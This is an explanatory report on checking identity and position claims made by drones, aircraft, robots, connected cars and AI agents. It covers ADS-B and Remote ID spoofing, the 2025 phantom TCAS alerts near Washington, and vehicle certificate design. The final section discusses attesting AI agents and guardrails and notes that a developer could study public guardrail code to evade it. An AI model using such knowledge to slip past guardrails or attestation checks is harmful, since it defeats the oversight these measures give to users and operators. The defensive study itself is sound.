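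One way to check a drone's reported position is to compare it with the strength of the radio signal that carried it. Signals weaken with distance, so a strong signal from a drone that reports being far away is suspicious. In preliminary simulations presented in September, Ward, Isaacson and colleagues (2026, *Detecting Falsified UAV Telemetry*) could detect a drone broadcasting a false location this way. They also plan to use the signal's direction and the shift in its frequency caused by the drone's motion.

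This kind of detection would work on today's unsigned broadcasts, with no change to drones or to the law. But detection is easier in simulations than outdoors. Buildings block and reflect radio waves, and transmitters vary in power, so a real system would have to avoid flagging drones that broadcast their true position. I would want to see error rates from outdoor flights before letting police rely on it. The method also tests only the location, so a drone that broadcast its true position under another drone's serial number would pass.

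### Tracing an operator

When the broadcast is accurate, Remote ID can lead police to an operator even without the registry, because the message gives the position of the controls and an officer can go there to talk to the pilot. One big-city agency told GAO that Remote ID could also help it enforce a local law on where drones may take off. The FAA expected Remote ID to let police quickly stop people it called "clueless and careless", who may only need the rules explained, so that police could concentrate on those with bad intentions.

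This works less well for drones that fly themselves. The regulation is written for drones with a "person manipulating the flight controls", whose location the drone must report. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) describes a commercial operator whose staff watch for nearby aircraft from an operations centre and can direct its drones around them. An officer may be able to tell from the location of such a centre which company to call, but there is no pilot nearby to question. The registry then matters more, but it names the aircraft's owner, who may not be the company operating it that day. Neither the broadcast nor the registry identifies the software in control.

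### Copied serial numbers and silent drones

When a drone broadcasts a serial number copied from another drone, the registry lookup works as intended but identifies the wrong person. That owner then has to show that their drone was somewhere else. Police should therefore treat a match as a lead and confirm it by finding the drone or the pilot, using other sensors, or checking the owner's flight records.

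If two drones broadcast the same number in different cities at the same time, comparing the broadcasts would reveal the copying. But the signals have a short range, and no national system collects them. The networked data in GAO's fourth recommendation could help, although GAO asked for it mainly to manage traffic. Collecting it would also create a record of where everyone's drones had been.

Many commenters on the FAA's rule made a simpler objection, that people who intend to break the law will not broadcast at all. Remote ID can help find their drones only by ruling out the ones that do broadcast. Justice Department officials told GAO that it may help the FBI separate registered drones from unregistered ones that could have a criminal purpose. But a missing broadcast is weak evidence on its own, because the drone may be a light recreational model that doesn't have to broadcast, its equipment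 may have failed, or the receiver may be out of range.

Finding a drone that doesn't broadcast Remote ID takes radar, cameras or other sensors, and stopping one takes legal authority that local police used to lack. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2024) urged Congress to revisit that authority. A December 2025 law allows state, local and tribal police to act against a drone that poses a credible threat to people, large public gatherings or critical infrastructure. Checking whether a drone broadcasts a valid-looking ID is not enough to determine whether it poses such a threat.

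## What has ADS-B in aviation shown?

Crewed aircraft announced themselves by radio long before drones had to, using a system called Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft with ADS-B regularly broadcasts its identity, altitude, velocity and position, which it gets from satellite navigation, without being asked. Controllers, other pilots and hobbyists on the ground can receive the message.

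ADS-B identifies each aircraft by a 24-bit address, which allows about 16.8 million combinations. Each country has a block of addresses and assigns them to the aircraft on its register. An observer can work out the country from the address and look for the aircraft and its owner in that country's records. Aircraft also send a callsign, usually a flight number or registration.

The message also includes a grade for the quality of the position, from 0 to 11, but the aircraft's own equipment assigns it. According to EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, an 11 means the aircraft is within 7.5 metres of its reported position, and a 0 means the uncertainty exceeds 20 nautical miles (37 km).

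### Why the messages have no authentication

ADS-B came from an effort to reduce radio congestion, as Longo, Ratto and colleagues explain in *Unknown Target*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference. Older radar stations queried every aircraft in range, and all the replies shared one frequency. Unique addresses let a station query one aircraft at a time, and ADS-B then made queries unnecessary. The addresses were designed to tell aircraft apart, not to stop one from posing as another.

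The messages are also only 56 or 112 bits long. A 64-byte signature like the one in the drone standards is 512 bits, so it would fill more than four of the longest messages on a channel where engineers were trying to reduce congestion. Each message carries parity bits, but like the error correction in Remote ID, they don't stop forgeries. A signing scheme would also need most of the world's countries to agree on whose keys to trust, and airlines to refit aircraft that fly for decades. Some newer systems, including one for road vehicles, do sign their messages.

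A flight in November 2026 shows that the address may not be enough to identify an aircraft. *Mystery Flight From Rome to Tehran Puts Aircraft Tracking Deception in the Spotlight* (Cenciotti, 2026) describes a business jet that left Rome at about 01:10 UTC on 3 November, reached Tehran three hours and 20 minutes later and stayed for about eight hours. Its address was in the block assigned to Italy and its callsign resembled an Italian registration, but neither matched any aircraft in public databases. ItaMilRadar, the tracking website that first reported the flight, thought Italy's intelligence services might have been operating it.

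Nobody has confirmed that, and a gap in public databases does not prove that an identity is false. The controllers and airports that handled the jet may have known whose it was. But a member of the public who looked up the address in Italy's register would have found no owner to hold responsible, even though the aircraft was real and its reported position was apparently correct.

The lack of authentication also affects permissions. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found similar weaknesses in the applications that pilots and controllers use to exchange text messages. It warned that an attacker could send a fake message canceling a clearance, the permission from a controller to proceed.

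### A false track on a public website

Websites such as ADS-B Exchange and Flightradar24 combine data from thousands of volunteers, who run radio receivers and send the data they collect to the sites over the internet. False data can therefore get onto the map without anyone transmitting a false radio signal.

Early on 28 January 2026, one of the Boeing 747s that carry the US president seemed, on a flight-tracking map, to be flying back and forth over Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate in Florida under the callsign VANCE1. Over about two hours, its track drew a popular meme image of Vice President JD Vance, shaded by the colours the map uses for different altitudes. A second drawing appeared the next day under the identities of two presidential aircraft. Know Your Meme's *Air Force One J.D. Vance Meme Spoof* collects posts from the people who first noticed the tracks and quotes one user who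 claimed that the prankster had broadcast fake signals from radios on the ground.

People who examined the data at the time concluded otherwise. They discussed it on Hacker News, a technology forum, in a thread that wubin posted as *Somebody used spoofed ADSB signals to raster the meme of JD Vance*. The first person to reply disputed the title. The track appeared on ADS-B Exchange but not on five other trackers, although volunteers typically send their data to several sites and many receivers cover that part of Florida. ADS-B Exchange had labelled the source of the data "other".

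Users also noticed that the supposed 747 was at about 50,000 feet with a ground speed of only 80 knots. Those figures show that no real aircraft flew the route, but a forged radio signal could have carried them too. The flight's absence from the other trackers is better evidence, and makes it very likely that somebody uploaded false data to one website. A weak signal that reached a single volunteer is still possible. Fan (2026), in *A fake Air Force One seemed to appear over the United States*, later reported that the prank had affected only a website's map, but gave no new evidence. No official finding has settled the question, so the conclusion still rests on what users worked out.

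ADS-B Exchange reportedly responded by blocking access to the two aircraft's histories. One commenter proposed the more general remedy of flagging any odd track that comes from a single receiver in an area with many. That might have caught the Florida drawings, which seemed to come from only one receiver, according to a user's February post in *Bogus tracks GL7T D-AGLO 3C5D8F*, a thread on ADS-B Exchange's forum.

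The same user described a case that would be harder to catch. On 4 February the site showed a private jet taking off from Munich, but live video of the runway showed no such aircraft. Several of the jet's other recent flights looked like copies of airline flights, and on one it crossed the Atlantic about half an hour too fast. Yet the site usually listed four or more receivers tracking it. The user wondered whether somebody had hacked the volunteers' software, but nobody in the thread settled the question. If the user's account is right, agreement between several receivers is weak evidence that a flight is real unless the site's operators know the receivers are separate.

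### Phantom aircraft near Washington

The alerts near Washington on 1 March 2025 appeared in the cockpit, where pilots had to act on them. That made them more serious than information on a public website, which airline pilots don't use to avoid collisions.

The alerts came from the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which is separate from ADS-B and works independently of air traffic control. A TCAS unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their replies to calculate their distance and direction. If another aircraft may be getting too close, the unit issues a traffic advisory, a warning. If the danger is greater, it issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend. Pilots must obey that order immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else. Like ADS-B messages, the transponder replies have no authentication.

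For about three hours that Saturday morning, crews approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received alerts about an aircraft that nobody could find. Several crews told the tower they had seen nothing, and controllers said they knew of no traffic there. Longo and colleagues identified ten affected flights from recordings of radio calls. Eight reported resolution advisories, and three of those broke off their landings. The other two reported only traffic advisories. A month earlier, an Army helicopter and an airliner had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people.

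ADS-B preserved much of the evidence about the alerts, although it didn't cause them. During a resolution advisory, an aircraft also broadcasts an ADS-B message that describes the threat, and public trackers had stored 110 of these messages. In all but four, the intruder was at exactly the same altitude. The intruder had no 24-bit address, but that alone would not have shown that it wasn't a real aircraft, because TCAS still has to protect pilots from aircraft with older transponders that don't send one.

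Longo and colleagues argue that the pattern fits a deliberate attack that created a "ghost" aircraft. They also developed a way to estimate where such signals come from, using the threat reports that affected aircraft broadcast. In simulations of the most plausible kind of attack, the median error was 855 metres. For the Washington incident, reports from two encounters narrowed the source to an area of about 4.3 square kilometres. Investigators could have had that estimate within an hour of the first alert. Its accuracy is hard to judge without a published position for the transmitter.

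The competing explanation is that the US government set off the alerts by accident. At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz said he had learned that the Secret Service and the Navy were testing anti-drone technology on a frequency similar to the one TCAS uses. He said the FAA had warned them against it (Funk, 2025, *Secret Service anti-drone test accidentally sent D.C. flights urgent cockpit alerts*). In April, members of a House committee wrote that the FAA had analysed the radio spectrum and attributed the interference to Secret Service counter-drone equipment near the approach path. Their letter, which Longo and colleagues quote, lists ten resolution advisories instead of eight. The difference may be because the letter includes Coast Guard aircraft, while the eight in the study all involved airline flights.

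Official testing seems the more likely cause. The reconstruction is good evidence that the aircraft received signals resembling another aircraft's replies, but it can't show whether the sender intended the resemblance. The estimated source is close to a restricted zone, where government security equipment would not be surprising. The FAA's analysis is the only evidence that identifies a sender, but the public knows of it only through the letter. When Longo and colleagues wrote their paper, neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had published an explanation.

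In either case, the incident casts doubt on an earlier assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that false TCAS alerts were unlikely outside a laboratory. The independent checks worked, since neither the pilots, looking outside, nor the tower found another aircraft, but they took longer than the pilots had to respond. Pilots must obey TCAS instructions at once because a real conflict leaves no time to investigate, so a convincing false alert can change an aircraft's path before anyone establishes that it is false.

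### Honest aircraft in the wrong place

An aircraft can also broadcast a false position when its identity is genuine and its equipment is working properly. ADS-B transmits whatever position the navigation receiver calculates, and counterfeit satellite signals can make that position wrong. As with drones, a digital signature wouldn't help.

Aviation Week's *Spoofing* attributes most spoofing to war zones, where armed forces and other groups send false signals to misdirect drones and military aircraft. Airliners receive these signals too. Pilots generally notice jamming, which blocks satellite signals altogether, and can rely on other navigation systems. Spoofing may produce no warning in the cockpit, and some aircraft don't recover before landing, so they can carry the error far beyond the area of interference.

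EASA publishes a running list of the flight information regions (large blocks of airspace used for air traffic services) most affected by interference. On 25 November 2026 it listed 43 regions for the previous seven days and 49 for the previous 30, with Ankara first on both lists. Most of these entries probably reflect jamming, since EASA marked spoofing in only six of the 43 and ten of the 49.

The list comes largely from ADS-B data. EASA looks for places where several aircraft report poor position grades after reporting good ones earlier in the flight. This works for jamming because the receiver detects the loss of satellite signals. A spoofed receiver may still report a good grade, so EASA also looks for physically impossible movements. For example, an aircraft whose reported position jumped 100 kilometres in ten seconds would have been travelling at 36,000 kilometres per hour. A false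 track that changed gradually would not trigger that test.

Counts of individual events are much less consistent. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, recorded 36,253 interference events in the 21 months to September 2024. It also cites a separate working group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. A Honeywell manager told Aviation Week that EASA had reported 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, a quarter of them during approach, and that the true number was thought to be 50 times higher, which would be 300,000. Honeywell sells equipment to counter spoofing, and the article doesn't explain the multiplier.

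Reporting rules account for some of the uncertainty. EASA wants every spoofing event reported, but it doesn't require airlines to report jamming that had no effect on safety. Fewer reports therefore wouldn't necessarily mean less interference.

The United States has had cases of spoofing far from any war. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) describes spoofing around Dallas in 2022 that confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures. Pilots fell back on ground-based navigation and radar guidance. GAO found that the FAA still lacks the tools to detect spoofing as it happens, so the agency investigates only after someone reports a problem. Officials blamed the lack of tools mainly on tight budgets.

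### How aviation checks a position

Aviation can tolerate unauthenticated broadcasts because it has several other ways to locate an aircraft. These methods depend on different equipment, so one fault or false signal is unlikely to affect them all.

| Check | What it measures | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Radar that questions transponders | The aircraft's distance and direction | The identity and altitude in the reply |
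| Multilateration | The transmitter's position | The identity in the message |
| Inertial navigation | Movement from a known starting point | That the starting point was right and errors haven't built up |
| Ground radio beacons | The aircraft's position relative to the beacons | That the beacons' signals are genuine |
| Looking out of the window | Whether an aircraft is visible | That weather and distance aren't hiding one |

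Multilateration locates a sender by comparing when its message reaches different receivers. Suppose an aircraft transmits at an unknown moment. The message travels at the speed of light, c, so a nearer receiver picks it up sooner. If receivers 1 and 2 are at distances d₁ and d₂ and get the message at times t₁ and t₂, then

d₁ − d₂ = c × (t₁ − t₂)

Subtracting one arrival time from another cancels out the unknown moment of transmission. If receiver 1 gets the message 10 microseconds after receiver 2, the aircraft is 3 kilometres closer to receiver 2. The points that fit this difference form a curved surface. A third and a fourth receiver each add another surface, and the aircraft is where the surfaces meet. ADS-B Exchange notes that its multilateration needs reception by four receivers. Their clocks must agree closely, because an error of one microsecond changes the calculated difference in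 distance by 300 metres.

The calculation uses the message's arrival times and ignores the position written in it, so it can locate an aircraft whose satellite navigation is wrong. Aireon, a company that receives ADS-B messages by satellite, sells a version that calculates positions from orbit. Multilateration can also expose a forged radio message sent from somewhere other than the position it reports. But it relies on receivers supplying genuine data, so it offers less protection when someone uploads false data directly to a website. It also can't establish who owns an aircraft, so four receivers could have confirmed the jet's route to Tehran without revealing anything more about its owner.

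Procedures determine whether anyone uses these checks in time. EASA advises crews to compare their position with sources other than satellites and to follow air traffic control closely. It also asks the organisations that run air traffic services to keep their ground beacons working. According to Aviation Week, a working group of pilots, controllers and other specialists found that the industry had been moving away from these beacons and urged it to reverse course.

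Other sensors also matter when an aircraft doesn't broadcast. Funk reports that the Army helicopter in the Washington collision had sent no ADS-B location for 730 days. Investigators checked the rest of its unit and found eight more helicopters that hadn't broadcast since 2023. The Army had switched the system off for most missions over the capital because it considered them sensitive, but the head of the safety board stressed that somebody also has to check that the equipment works. After the Army's practice came out at the hearing, the FAA said it would require all aircraft near the airport to broadcast.

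### Claims that no sensor can measure

These checks work because an aircraft is a physical object. It can't be in Florida and Washington at once, and a 747 can stay in the air only within a certain range of speeds. A relying party can measure much less about an AI agent, and the agent's provider can run many instances of it in different places at once.

Suitable receivers or a camera could confirm that a delivery drone is above the street where it reports being. But no sensor can detect which company operates the drone or whether that company has approval to deliver there, because those facts exist only in contracts and official records. The concert ticket site can verify even less. It has the network address each request came from, but the traffic in the Amazon case showed that an address reveals little about who controls an agent.

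For claims like these, a relying party needs a second source with its own knowledge. The ticket site could use contact details it already had to ask the fan whether they ordered two seats. A police officer could ask the FAA whether the drone's operator has approval for the area. The answer must not pass through the agent. A confirmation that the agent supplies and a log that its provider keeps may not be independent evidence. Both could be wrong for the same reason, like several entries on a tracking site that all came from one person.

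When nobody can answer in time, the safest response depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Pilots obey an unverified TCAS order because ignoring a real one could kill everyone on board. A ticket site can usually hold the seats for a few minutes without much harm, and take no payment until the fan replies.

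## How can a robot or driverless vehicle on the street be identified?

A driverless car carries number plates like any other car. A bystander can photograph the plate, and a police officer can look it up in the vehicle register to find the registered owner and the car's make, model and colour. A robotaxi's owner is usually a company, which the officer then has to contact. Neither the plate nor an ordinary register entry shows whether software was driving at the time, or whether the company's driverless permit covers that street.

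A plate is only printed characters, so it is easy to copy, and police have long dealt with cars that display another car's number. An officer can partly check for this by using the register, which would show, for example, that the plate on a red hatchback was issued to a white van. This check helps less with a fleet of hundreds of identical robotaxis.

Several US states require delivery robots on the pavement to display a unique number and the operator's name and contact details. This label is more useful than a number plate to a resident whose path is blocked, because it gives them someone to call. But a false label can carry a false phone number, so an officer who doubts one should get the operator's details from the authority that issued the permit, if it keeps a list the officer can reach.

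A more basic problem with humanoid robots is that someone might mistake one for a person. On 30 November 2026, China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for robot developers. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), under the guidelines robots should carry prominent markers identifying them as robots, and must not deliberately imitate people in ways that could mislead. A passer-by couldn't tell from such a marker whose robot it is.

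### China's codes for humanoid robots

In May 2026 China launched a platform that gives each humanoid robot its own identity code. The programme's leader is a standards committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to Jiang, in *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID*. The code has 29 characters in four parts, which Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) explains as follows:

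| Length | Part | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Country | Place of origin |
| 4 | Manufacturer | The company that made the robot |
| 6 | Model | Model and technical specifications |
| 17 | Serial number | The individual robot |

By early June the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots, covering over 200 models from more than 100 companies. Xinhua reporter 周 (2026) notes in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* that these robots include every one made by Unitree, one of the best-known manufacturers.

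The code identifies a robot's maker, not its user. Guangming Daily mentions a humanoid that reportedly startled passers-by in Macau in March before police took it away. Officers could have learned from a code who built the robot, and sales records might have led them to a buyer, but neither would show who had sent it out that day. The committee's chair, Xie Shaofeng, hopes the scheme will help settle whether a user's mistake or a defect caused an accident, but he told 周 that this is hard without trustworthy real-time data. A code can link such data to the right robot, but something else has to record the data.

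The accompanying standard also requires a service company that replaces a key part of a robot to get authorization, link the code to the robot again and repeat the tests. This rule is sensible for hardware, but a software update can change a robot's behaviour more than a new arm would.

The codes do not seem to be compulsory yet, though accounts differ. Guangming Daily reports that only group standards exist so far, which in China are voluntary and published by industry bodies, and that mandatory standards are being prepared. The state broadcaster CGTN describes a rule of "no code, no market access", but in November the ministry was still consulting on a regulation that would require codes.

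That draft covers all robots, including industrial and service robots, and was open for comment until 5 December. It relies on a voluntary national standard that becomes binding in practice once a regulation cites it, as the technology site IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码* (2026) explains. Under the draft's main terms, summarised in the financial news site 中财网's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026), a manufacturer would obtain codes from the platform, put one on every robot before it leaves the factory, and report the codes it has used within 20 working days.

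A manufacturer could normally request up to three times as many codes as the number of robots it built the previous year. The platform would cancel any codes the manufacturer had not reported by the end of the following January. This would limit the number of valid codes that don't belong to a robot. The manufacturer would be responsible for the accuracy of its reports.

### Reading a code and checking it

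The draft requires each robot to carry its code in at least three forms: stored digitally, readable by people and readable by machines. The code must be permanent and hard to remove. Like the anti-tamper stickers on drones, these measures protect the code on a genuine robot but don't stop someone from putting the same code on another robot.

The rule, as summarized by 中财网, does not require the robot to hold a secret key or sign anything. A scan could therefore show that a code exists and belongs to a certain model, but a copy of the code on another robot of that model would give the same result. A failed lookup would also prove little, because a new robot could be absent from the records for up to 20 working days. For robots sold before the rule takes effect, the manufacturer would report its own serial numbers instead.

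It is also unclear how much of this a passer-by can do today. Guangming Daily describes scanning a robot on the street with a phone to see its maker, model and production date. But a week later, the Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) described dedicated "ID cards" as still to come. *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (周, 2026) reports that in August the ministry's plan for humanoid standards listed a mechanism for recognising the codes as work to be done. China is developing identity codes for software agents separately.

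### Cars that sign what they broadcast

In vehicle-to-vehicle communication, a car broadcasts its position, speed and recent path by radio up to ten times a second, so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a likely collision. Unlike Remote ID and ADS-B, the system requires a digital signature on every message, which gives it much stronger protection.

Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, describe the design that a partnership of carmakers developed with the US Department of Transportation. It works like this:

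1. In a secure setting, the car's radio unit receives an enrolment certificate, which serves as its passport. Only certified types of device qualify.
2. The unit uses this certificate to request a large supply of pseudonym certificates. Each contains a public key but no name, plate number or other real-world identifier.
3. The car signs its messages with the key for one pseudonym certificate, then switches to another after, for example, five minutes.
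4. A receiving car checks the signature, the certificate and a list of revoked devices before it decides whether to warn its driver.
5. If a message looks wrong, the receiving car can send an encrypted report to a misbehaviour authority, which compares reports from many cars.
6. If the authority concludes that a device is faulty or malicious, it adds the device to the revocation list. Another body blocks the enrolment certificate so that the device can't get new pseudonyms.

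### Why each car needs so many certificates

The certificates rotate to protect privacy. If a car always used the same one, anyone with receivers in two places could tell that it had passed both. Most private cars have a single registered owner, so this could reveal a person's movements.

In the published design, each car has at least 20 certificates valid in any given week and stores enough for one to three years, or about 1,000 to 3,100 certificates. For 300 million vehicles, the system would have to issue around 300 billion certificates a year.

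In an earlier field trial, each certificate was valid for its own five-minute period, so a vehicle would need 105,120 certificates a year. A three-year supply would have taken too much storage, and more than 95% of the certificates would have expired unused because the average American commutes for less than an hour a day.

Allowing 20 certificates at once saves storage but creates another weakness. Someone who took control of one radio unit could pose as many cars, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) warned that having several credentials valid at once could amplify an attack. A signature therefore shows that an enrolled device sent a message, but messages signed with 20 different certificates may all come from the same device.

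The design also tries to stop the organisations that run it from tracking drivers. A registration authority knows which car is asking for certificates but can't read them. A separate certificate authority creates them without knowing which car will receive them. To avoid sending thousands of public keys, the car picks one secret number, a, and sends A = aG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. As with any key pair, A doesn't reveal a. For certificate number i, the registration authority calculates

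Bᵢ = A + f(i)G

where f is a scrambling function that the car provides. The certificate authority then adds a random number of its own, cᵢ, so that

public key = Bᵢ + cᵢG

private key = a + f(i) + cᵢ

The certificate authority encrypts cᵢ and the finished certificate so that only the car can read them. Only the car has a, so only it can work out the private key. The registration authority doesn't know cᵢ, so it can't recognise the finished certificate when the car broadcasts it. The registration authority also shuffles requests from many cars before passing them on, so that the certificate authority can't tell which requests came from the same car.

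### Removing a car without naming it

Each certificate contains a value derived from two secret seeds, so the revocation list doesn't need to include every certificate of every revoked car, which would make it enormous. Two separate organisations hold the seeds, and each hashes its seed every week to produce the next one.

To revoke a car's certificates, the misbehaviour authority publishes the car's two seeds for the current week. Any other car can hash these seeds forward and recognise all of the revoked car's remaining certificates. Nobody can reverse the hash to find the seeds for earlier weeks, so the car's past journeys stay private.

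The list could still be too large for some cars' memory. Brecht and colleagues assume that each car can store at least 10,000 entries, or about 400 kilobytes. In a system of 300 million vehicles, revoking 0.1% would produce 300,000 entries, 30 times that minimum. A car with little storage would keep only the entries most relevant to it, such as those for its own area, and might accept messages from a revoked car that had travelled from elsewhere. To distribute the list, one proposal is for cars to pass it to one another as they drive. In a simulation, a single roadside unit could supply the Zurich area this way within a few hours.

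This process removes a car from the system without revealing its owner. The registration authority blocks the enrolment certificate but doesn't disclose it to the misbehaviour authority. That suits private drivers, but it means a police officer with a receiver can't use a pseudonym certificate to trace a driverless car. Remote ID instead uses a permanent serial number that officials can look up.

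The design does include identification certificates, which offer no such anonymity. A vehicle could use one, for example, to prove to roadside equipment that it may enter a closed road. A regulator could plausibly require robotaxis to carry them too, since a company's fleet has a weaker claim to anonymity than a private driver. The privacy of passengers' journeys would still need protection.

### Slow deployment

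In January 2017, the US Department of Transportation proposed requiring this kind of radio in new cars and other light vehicles, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. In the meantime, the Federal Communications Commission had given more than half of the radio band reserved for vehicles to Wi-Fi and similar uses. It also moved the rest to a cellular technology incompatible with the older, Wi-Fi-based one.

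In Europe, Volkswagen began fitting Wi-Fi-based vehicle-to-vehicle radio to its Golf around 2020. EU governments had rejected rules favouring that technology in 2019, after a dispute with supporters of the cellular version. China backed the cellular version and in 2024 chose 20 pilot cities for connecting vehicles with roadside equipment. By the end of 2024, none of the US, the EU or China required vehicle-to-vehicle radio in all new cars.

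The dispute over radios is only part of the explanation. A car's warnings depend on other cars broadcasting, so the first buyers get little for their money. The credential system also needs several independent organisations to run it, because a single organisation that held certain roles together could track drivers. In 2016 *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* listed as an open question who would operate such a system, and found no consensus on whether to revoke pseudonyms at all.

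### What a valid certificate leaves open

As with drones, a valid signature doesn't make the reported position true. Brecht and colleagues describe a car that reports itself three metres to the left of its true position, which would set off warnings in oncoming traffic. Other cars could notice the conflict and report it, but the first car to receive the false message has no earlier reports to rely on.

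The certificate also belongs to the radio unit, and the design assumes that the unit's keys are in secure hardware. Like a drone's serial number, the certificate doesn't identify the software in control. A pseudonym certificate doesn't show whether the car has a permit to drive itself, either.

Driverless cars also undermine an assumption behind the original risk assessment, which concluded that an attack on the credential system would not directly endanger lives because messages would only trigger warnings and a person would decide what to do. In a driverless car, software makes that decision. If it brakes hard because of a radio message alone, a false message could cause a crash, so the software needs to check the message against the car's cameras, radar or other sensors first.

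## What can trusted hardware prove about a running agent?

Remote ID, vehicle certificates and China's robot codes identify an aircraft, a radio unit or a robot's body, but not the software in control. Attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about which software a machine is running, can supply some of that information. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry standards body, defines attestation as a process that determines whether a device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software without unauthorised changes.

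The evidence has to come from hardware because an altered program can still report that it is unaltered. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares an agent's own record of its actions to the logbook an aircraft's crew writes. The logbook may be accurate, but an investigator who doubts the crew would rather have the flight recorder, which the manufacturer sealed.

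### From start-up to verdict

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component with its own memory that the rest of the machine can reach only through a fixed set of commands. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) specifies how it works. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023; IETF RFC 9334) defines the roles involved in handling attestation evidence.

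Suppose the ticket site wants to check the server that runs a fan's shopping assistant. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. When the server starts, a small piece of trusted code hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on up to the agent. Each hash is called a measurement.
2. The server sends each measurement to the TPM, which adds it to a running total in a register.
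3. The site's checking service, called the verifier, sends a nonce as a challenge.
4. The TPM signs the register's value together with the nonce, using a private key that it never reveals.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It also checks a certificate showing that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and compares the register with the value that approved software would produce.
6. The verifier sends the site a signed verdict, and the site decides whether to sell the tickets.

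The running total in step 2 works like this, where ‖ means joining two strings together:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Changing any program, or the order in which the programs load, changes the final value. Malicious software can add further measurements, but it can't remove its own, which the server recorded before running it. The TPM also won't use its attestation key to sign outside data that imitates one of its own reports, so the server's software can't write a false report and have the chip sign it.

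The TPM doesn't stop bad software from running. TCG lets a machine enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. The TPM doesn't inspect the software either, because it relies on the server to send measurements. The report's accuracy therefore depends on the first piece of code in step 1. TCG calls this code a root of trust, meaning a component that nobody could detect misbehaving. The verifier therefore has to rely on certificates from whoever built it.

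The nonce proves that the chip signed the report after the challenge, but the measurements may be much older. If a server started a month ago, its chip can sign month-old measurements today, and these may not reflect a later attack on the running program. Birkholz and colleagues add that the software could also change just after the report.

The agent can also collect a verdict in advance and show it to many sites, which Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model. This would suit the delivery drone because a police officer's phone could check the verdict offline with a stored public key, as with the IETF's signed drone messages. The verdict would have to name a key that the drone uses to sign its broadcasts, or another drone could replay it.

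### Protecting the agent while it runs

A TPM reports what a server loaded, but it doesn't prevent the cloud company, or an attacker who has taken over its systems, from reading or altering the agent's memory afterwards. Confidential computing prevents this by having the processor set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the server's operating system can't read. The processor also measures the software that starts there and signs a report on it.

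*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six such platforms. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. All three protect the main processor's memory, but large AI models mostly run on accelerators. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator extends the protection to its own memory and produces a separate attestation report, so a verifier has to check both the processor's report and the accelerator's.

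The protection slows models only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that it reduced an H100's throughput by 4–8%, and by less with larger workloads. On ordinary processors, it reduced throughput by under 10% and increased response times by less than 20%. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that attesting a language model on a newer NVIDIA chip caused no further slowdown, because the attestation software doesn't interfere with the model's work.

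Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% said their organisations had confidential computing in production and 57% said they were testing it. The survey covered all kinds of computing, not just agents. Forough and colleagues found no established framework that protects a whole agent system, including its memory, its tools and the other agents it works with.

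### Experiments with attested agents

A developer may advertise that an agent uses a guardrail, a filter that checks its replies or actions, without actually running one. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a way for users to check. They put an open-source guardrail in a small public program and ran it in a protected area on Amazon's cloud. The developer's private agent loads inside that program, which handles everything going in and out. For a message x and a reply r, the hardware signs

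m = measurement of the public program

d = H(x, r)

The user can calculate both values independently. If they match, the public program produced this reply to this message. The developer doesn't have to reveal the agent's design.

The checks caught all ten simulated changes to the guardrail's code, as well as 100 altered reports and 100 altered replies. Running in the protected area made the guardrail and the agent 25–38% slower. Producing a report took about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The main cost came from needing more memory, which raised the server price from $0.0104 to $0.192 an hour, or from $8 to roughly $140 a month.

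The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof that it had run. In the researchers' test, it caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. A malicious developer could also study the public code to find ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the proof as evidence of safety. The proof also didn't cover the language model, because the agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service.

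*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs many agents in one protected virtual machine, along with a language model on a protected H100 GPU. Omega's attestation reports cover the platform, the model, the agent's code, the rules the agent must follow, the user's input and the result.

Measuring all of this for every request would be slow, because attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega can reuse these results, so a later request needs only about 0.2 seconds to attest the new input and output. Excluding measurement time, each step of a task took 7% longer on average in Omega than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter way of separating programs.

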